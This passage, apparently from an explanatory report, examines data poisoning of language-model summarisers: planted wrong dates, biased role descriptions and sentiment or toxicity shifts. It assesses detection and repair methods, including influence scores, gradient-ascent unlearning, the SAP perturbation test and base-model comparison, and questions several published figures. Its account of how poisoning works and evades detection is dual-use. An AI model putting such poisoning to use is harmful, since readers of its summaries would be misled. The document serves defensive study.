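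That number does not apply directly to summaries with a wrong date or a lost role. The garbled text was an overt failure that appeared only after a trigger. Clean documents do not normally contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the link between the trigger and the garbled text. When a poisoned summariser has no trigger, every accurate summary in its training set counteracts the altered ones. The share of altered examples is therefore likely to matter more than it did for the garbled text. The 2024 experiments on summaries cannot be used to test this, because every training set had 2,000 examples and the number of altered ones rose along with their share.

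Contamination of 5% to 20% is high for an attacker who can only slip examples into someone else's dataset, since it means 1,500 to 6,000 altered summaries in a set of 30,000. But Thota and Nilizadeh assume that the attacker publishes the whole dataset or a finished model, and so can alter any number of summaries. Their experiments are realistic for that situation, provided a developer uses the dataset or model without checking it properly. At 5% contamination, a random sample of 100 training pairs would almost certainly include an altered summary, but the person checking would have to compare each summary with its source to recognise it.

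Companies also buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate such a contractor, but add that researchers have studied how feasible this is less than they have studied the feasibility of altering public web pages. Chen and colleagues suspect that people have already used editing to plant misinformation or bias in open models, but give no example. The experiments described here show what tampering can do but cannot be used to estimate how often it happens.

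Most of the evidence comes from small open models, because researchers can inspect and alter them freely. Keeping a model's weights private stops outsiders from editing them directly but does not prevent every attack. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) tested malicious instructions and poisoned fine-tuning data on disease prevention, diagnosis and treatment, and found both open and proprietary models vulnerable. A hospital that fine-tunes a proprietary model on its own notes still depends on the accuracy of those notes.

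### Tampering or ordinary error

A wrong month in a summary looks the same whether someone planted the error or the model made it on its own. Accidental faults in training data can also be more common than the planted ones in these experiments, as they were in the XSum reference summaries that Maynez and colleagues examined.

A developer therefore needs to know how often a model fails without tampering. GPT-4o flagged up to 30% of the summaries by the untampered eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Suppose a fine-tuned version of that model made errors in 35% of its summaries. The increase could come from tampering, careless reference summaries or a harder set of documents. To separate these causes, the developer could fine-tune the same original model on a clean copy of the data and test both fine-tuned versions on the same documents.

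Errors that consistently lean one way would be a reason to suspect tampering. If a council's summariser kept moving job losses to later dates, never earlier ones, someone might have wanted the cuts to seem less urgent. But untampered models also make errors that lean one way, such as the broadened scientific claims that Peters and Chin-Yee found. Stronger evidence would be an earlier copy of the training data in which the same summaries gave the right dates, and a record of who changed them.

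## Telling whether a summariser has been tampered with, and repairing it

A council can correct a wrong month in a summary without learning what caused the error. To find out whether someone tampered with the model, it has to examine the training data or test the model on many documents. A developer who fine-tuned the model can look for altered training pairs, but one who downloaded a finished model usually doesn't have the training data and so can't trace the model's behaviour to particular examples.

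Thota and Nilizadeh propose two methods. When the training data is available, they look for the examples that changed the model most, check those for signs of tampering, and make the model unlearn the ones that fail. When only the model is available, they measure how easily small changes to a document's opening sentences make the summary leave those sentences out. They tested both methods on the nine small open models they had poisoned. No independent group appears to have published a replication.

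### Finding the examples that changed the model most

An influence score is an estimate of how much one training example changed a model's behaviour. The exact answer would require retraining the model without that example, so a set of 30,000 examples would need 30,000 retrainings. An influence function, according to *IF-GUIDE* (2025), instead estimates how the output would change if a developer added or removed the example. Thota and Nilizadeh use this version:

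$$I(i,t) = -\nabla L(t)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(i)$$

Here $i$ is a training pair, $t$ is a trusted pair and $L$ is the loss. The gradient $\nabla L(i)$ lists, for each weight in the model, the rate at which the loss on pair $i$ rises as that weight increases. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss over the whole training set. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ gives more importance to weights that the rest of the data constrains less.

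Suppose a model has only two weights, $H$ can be ignored, and the trusted pair has gradient (2, 0). A training pair with gradient (3, 0) scores −6, so giving it more importance in training would lower the loss on the trusted pair. A pair with gradient (−4, 1) scores 8, so giving it more importance would raise that loss. A pair with gradient (0, 5) scores 0 because it affects a different weight.

Thota and Nilizadeh approximate $H^{-1}$ to save time and average each training pair's scores over 1,000 trusted documents. They rank the pairs by absolute score and keep the top 20%. They reason that an altered summary conflicts with the rest of the data, so it has to change the weights more than an ordinary one to have any effect. *Delta-Influence* (2024) similarly uses influence functions to trace and unlearn poisoned images.

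Unusual but honest summaries can also have high scores, and so can very helpful ones, because the ranking uses absolute values. Thota and Nilizadeh therefore check the top 20% for factual distortion with AlignScore and for bias with their count of harmful descriptors. They also use a sentiment classifier and a toxicity filter. They add any pair that fails one or more of these checks to the list for unlearning.

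The method needs trusted data. For developers who have none, Thota and Nilizadeh suggest treating low-influence training pairs as clean, but this advice is circular because calculating the influence scores requires trusted data.

### How many altered examples the checks find

Results were weakest for Vicuna-13B, a 13-billion-parameter open model. The table shows its results for training sets in which 10% of the summaries were altered. Recall is the share of altered examples that the checks flag, and the last column is the product of the two before it.

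| Aim of the tampering | Altered examples in the top 20% | Published recall | Found overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment inversion | 80% | 88% | 70% |
| Toxicity | 76% | 89% | 68% |
| Factual distortion | 74% | 86% | 64% |
| Representational bias | 71% | 84% | 60% |

The published recall can cover only the examples that reached the checks, because it is higher than the share of altered examples that fell in the top 20%. Elsewhere in the paper, Thota and Nilizadeh give that share as 87% to 89%, which would allow a recall of 84%. But the highest share in their table is 86%, and they report recalls of up to 94%, which is more than even a share of 89% would allow.

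Across the nine models, the overall share detected would be 60% to 69% for bias and 70% to 80% for sentiment inversion, so the covert aims were somewhat harder to detect.

In a set of 10,000 pairs with 1,000 biased summaries, Vicuna's top 20% would contain 710 biased summaries and 1,290 honest ones. At the published precision of 86%, the checks would flag about 596 biased summaries and 97 honest ones. Removing the flagged summaries would leave 404 biased ones, or 4.3% of the remaining set. Discarding the whole top 20% instead would leave 290, or 3.6%, but would also remove 1,290 honest summaries.

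The 20% cut-off is a bigger problem when tampering is widespread. Thota and Nilizadeh say their method covers sets with up to half of the examples altered. If half were altered, the top 20% could contain at most 40% of the altered examples, even with a perfect ranking.

Recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8% against an adversary who knew how the method worked. Other dataset-cleaning methods also have limits. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that their poisoned data survived 11 dataset-level defences, and they recommend auditing the trained model as well.

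### Unlearning by raising the loss

Ordinary training changes a model's weights to lower the loss. Gradient-ascent unlearning does the reverse for the flagged examples, which makes the model less likely to reproduce them:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha \sum_{i \in B} \nabla L(i)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, $B$ is a small batch of flagged pairs, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Thota and Nilizadeh take up to 50 steps, with 16 pairs per batch. Every ten steps, they measure ROUGE-1 on 500 clean examples and restore the previous version of the model if the score is below 95% of its original value.

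They compared this with other repairs on sets in which 10% of the examples were altered. They define "recovery" as the share of cases in which the model no longer showed the unwanted behaviour.

| Repair | Factual distortion | Bias | Average for all four aims | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without flagged examples | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18 minutes |
| Gradient ascent | 85.6% | 84.8% | 85.3% | 14 minutes |
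| Retraining only the affected parts of a divided dataset | 76.0% | 74.9% | 76.1% | 22 minutes |
| Removing the model parts most active on flagged examples | 70.1% | 68.8% | 70.0% | 8 minutes |

Unlearning lowered ROUGE-1 by only 0.004 on average, and the models went back to rewording their sources about as much as before the poisoning. But the stopping rule relies on ROUGE, which barely changes when a summary gives the wrong month. Developers can therefore use the rule to prevent serious damage to the prose, but not to check whether the model has stopped changing dates.

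There are also reasons to be cautious about the recovery figures. In a separate set of results, Vicuna's bias score was 82%, although the checks had found only about 60% of the altered examples. This is possible if the model learns the same pattern from all the examples, because unlearning some would weaken the effect of the rest. It is less likely for factual changes that each involve a different name or date. Recovery from bias is also measured using the descriptor count, which misses lost leadership roles. A later table gives an average recovery of 90.5%, apparently under the same conditions as the 85.3% figure.

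The 100% figure for retraining is also surprising, because this repair removes only the flagged examples. In the Vicuna illustration, 4.3% of the remaining summaries would still be biased. That share might have little visible effect, since reversing 5% of the summaries changed the models only slightly in the 2024 experiments. But Thota and Nilizadeh describe retraining as an upper bound, so the 100% may be an assumption rather than a measurement.

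Unlearning saves little time in this comparison. Calculating the influence scores takes another 14 minutes, and both repairs need the scores to decide which examples to remove, so unlearning takes 28 minutes in total and retraining takes 32. These figures do not support Thota and Nilizadeh's claim that their method is four to six times more efficient than full retraining. For larger models, they report about three hours for the scores and eight minutes for unlearning, against several hours for retraining. A developer who needed to unlearn repeatedly with the same scores would benefit most.

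### Does unlearning remove the cause?

Gradient ascent is an imprecise way to correct a single fact. If a 25-word summary has "May" in place of "March", the method raises the loss on the whole summary, including the 24 correct words. A model that had never seen the altered summary would still give those 24 words high probabilities. Someone who finds the wrong month could instead restore "March" and fine-tune the original model again on the corrected training set.

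Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, found related problems with image classifiers. They compared models after gradient ascent with models retrained without the unwanted examples. Most attempts either left the model nearly unchanged or damaged it badly. Some attempts to remove a small random set of examples succeeded, but only with the right step size and stopping point, which a developer would not know in advance. No attempt to remove the most influential examples succeeded, and these are the kind that Thota and Nilizadeh select for unlearning.

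These results may not carry over to summarisers, but a test with poisoned data was also discouraging. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods. They gave each method every poisoned example and up to a tenth of the computing time of the original training. No method removed the effects of every attack. Gradient ascent reduced the effects of some attacks on an image classifier but did not help similarly with GPT-2, a small language model that they had trained to judge film reviews.

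Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why repair can fail. Poisoned examples seem to move a model's weights further than ordinary examples do, so a short repair may not move them back. Poisoned examples also seem to move the weights in directions that clean examples barely affect, so more training on clean data may not undo the change. Both explanations come from experiments with simpler models.

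The researchers conclude that unlearning currently has limited benefit over retraining. Judging film reviews is simpler than summarising, so their results do not refute Thota and Nilizadeh's, but they make a recovery rate of 85% harder to accept without an independent test. *Position* (2026) argues that poisoning is a particularly informative test of unlearning because it shows whether the behaviour has gone, not just whether the model avoids repeating certain text.

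Thota and Nilizadeh report that models recovered immediately after unlearning, but they do not report whether the recovery lasts through later fine-tuning. A developer who updates a repaired model should therefore test it again with the same documents that exposed the problem.

### Testing a model without its training data

For a downloaded model, Thota and Nilizadeh use the fact that summarisers tend to rely on a document's opening sentences. They argue that poisoning strengthens this habit and makes it more fragile. To test a model, they make a small change to the opening, such as swapping letters or substituting a synonym, and record whether the summary now leaves out the changed sentence. Their score, Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations (SAP), is:

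$$\text{SAP} = \frac{e' - e}{e}$$

Here $e$ is the share of opening sentences that the model normally leaves out, and $e'$ is the share it leaves out after the changes. A model that normally leaves out 10% of opening sentences but leaves out 40% of altered ones scores 3.

Clean models averaged a score of 3.0, with a standard deviation of 1.5. When 10% of the training examples were altered, the average was 8.2 for sentiment inversion and 8.7 for toxicity. Thota and Nilizadeh set the threshold at 7.5 and report that it separated clean and poisoned models perfectly. They state that factual distortion and bias followed the same trend, but they give no separate scores for either, and their graph shows only sentiment and toxicity. The results are therefore weak evidence that SAP can detect factual distortion or bias.

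The threshold of 7.5 is three standard deviations above the clean average, but the stated rule is to flag a model whose score is at least two above it, which would be 6.0. Both thresholds give the same result for the reported averages of poisoned models, but a model that scored 7 would be flagged only at 6.0.

A more serious problem is that the highest possible score depends on how often a model normally drops opening sentences. Since $e'$ cannot exceed 1, the score cannot exceed:

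$$\frac{1-e}{e}$$

A model that normally drops more than 11.8% of opening sentences can therefore never reach 7.5, even if it drops every altered one. In their 2024 experiments, Thota and Nilizadeh measured drop rates of 12.6% to 30.8% for untampered versions of BART, T5 and Pegasus, so the highest scores those models could reach ranged from 6.9 down to 2.2.

Poisoned models could pass the threshold only if tampering made them keep more opening sentences than before. That is possible, because poisoned models copied more of their sources. But the published results do not include the poisoned models' normal drop rates, which would show whether this happened.

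Models that rarely drop an opening sentence have the opposite problem, because dividing by a small number produces a high score. SAP can be calculated from the 2024 results for two untampered models on the same news collection, averaged over the eleven kinds of change.

| Model | Normal drop rate | Drop rate after changes | SAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 12.6% | 80.9% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.1% | 37.0% | 6.3 |

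BART was far more easily disrupted, but Gemini had the higher score. With a threshold of 6.0, the test would flag Gemini as poisoned. A developer would learn more from the two drop rates than from SAP alone.

### Comparing a model with its starting point

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) take a different approach to detecting poisoning that uses no trigger, comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model. The method first finds the three tasks, out of 141, on which the two models' next-word predictions differ most. It then collects answers from both models and looks for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a task and in none of the base model's.

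They poisoned 108 versions of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to include certain content when writing verse, long stories or dialogue. The method identified the right task for 56 of them. In many of the rest, the attack had largely failed. The method identified the right task for 45 of the 53 models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of answers. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

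This low rate of false alarms depended on the base model. When Sun and colleagues left it out of the second step, the test flagged 28 of the 30 clean models on at least one task. Fine-tuning changes which phrases a model tends to use, even when nobody has tampered with the data. The one clean model that the full method flagged often used the phrase "make sure" when summarising dialogues.

A search for repeated wording works best against attacks that keep promoting the same product or claim. It would probably miss a summariser that changed a different fact each time, because no single wrong word would appear in 60% of the summaries. It could also miss one that replaced "led" with "worked on" for women, because the method discards any wording that the base model also uses, and "worked" is a common word. For the same reason, it missed two successful attacks that planted the word "Birds" in verse.

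A developer could keep the comparison but count errors instead of repeated phrases. Both models would summarise the same documents, and a checker would compare the summaries with their sources. To test for bias, both models would also summarise counterfactual pairs. Detecting small differences requires many documents. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of 35% from one of 30% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 1,400 summaries from each model. Fewer would be enough if the models tended to fail on the same documents more often than chance.

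Even a large difference between the summariser and its base model would not prove tampering, and the base model may have faults too. If someone tampered with the base model before the fine-tuning, both models could make the same errors, and the comparison would miss them. Comparing the summariser with a second base model from another developer would help to expose these errors.

### Records, clean data and retraining

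A council that has an earlier copy of the training data and a log of edits may not need influence scores. It can also store a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the council recorded the hash, so it won't reveal whether the supplier altered the summaries before delivery.

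Someone therefore has to compare at least some of the summaries with their sources. If a checker reads 300 random pairs and finds no alterations, the council can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the pairs are altered, provided the checker would recognise an alteration. If there are only 500 pairs, the council could check them all in about 42 hours, at five minutes per pair. To find bias, the checker would also have to compare summaries about men and women in similar roles.

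Retraining the original model is the most dependable repair when the developer knows which data is clean, but less so when the developer has only removed the examples that a detector flagged. The altered examples that remain can teach the retrained model the same behaviour, as Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion*. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which altering 1% of the training data harmed a model, and retraining without 80% of the altered examples did not remove the harm.

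Those studies mainly concern image classifiers, and some of the attacks used triggers. Leftover biased examples may do less harm to a summariser poisoned without a trigger, because the unbiased summaries counteract them. But the checks missed about 40% of the biased examples for Vicuna, twice the share left in by the retraining test, so removing only the flagged examples may not be enough.

Retraining on a smaller set of document-summary pairs whose origin is known would be safer. Thota and Nilizadeh's method already requires 1,000 trusted documents with summaries, and a developer who has those could fine-tune the original model on them. The result might be less polished than a model trained on 30,000 pairs, but it would not be trained on any of the suspect data.

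Training a tampered model further on clean data can restore much of its overall accuracy without removing every effect of the tampering. When Pawelczyk and colleagues tried this on an image classifier poisoned to reduce its accuracy, accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% of a retrained model. But the same treatment typically failed against attacks aimed at particular images. A summariser could similarly regain its general quality and still get one kind of story wrong.

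If a council has only a downloaded summariser and cannot find out how its publisher trained it, replacing it may be easier than proving that someone tampered with it. A general language model from another source can write summaries from an instruction alone, without a fine-tuning set that an attacker could alter. The council would still need to check its summaries, because it will make ordinary errors.
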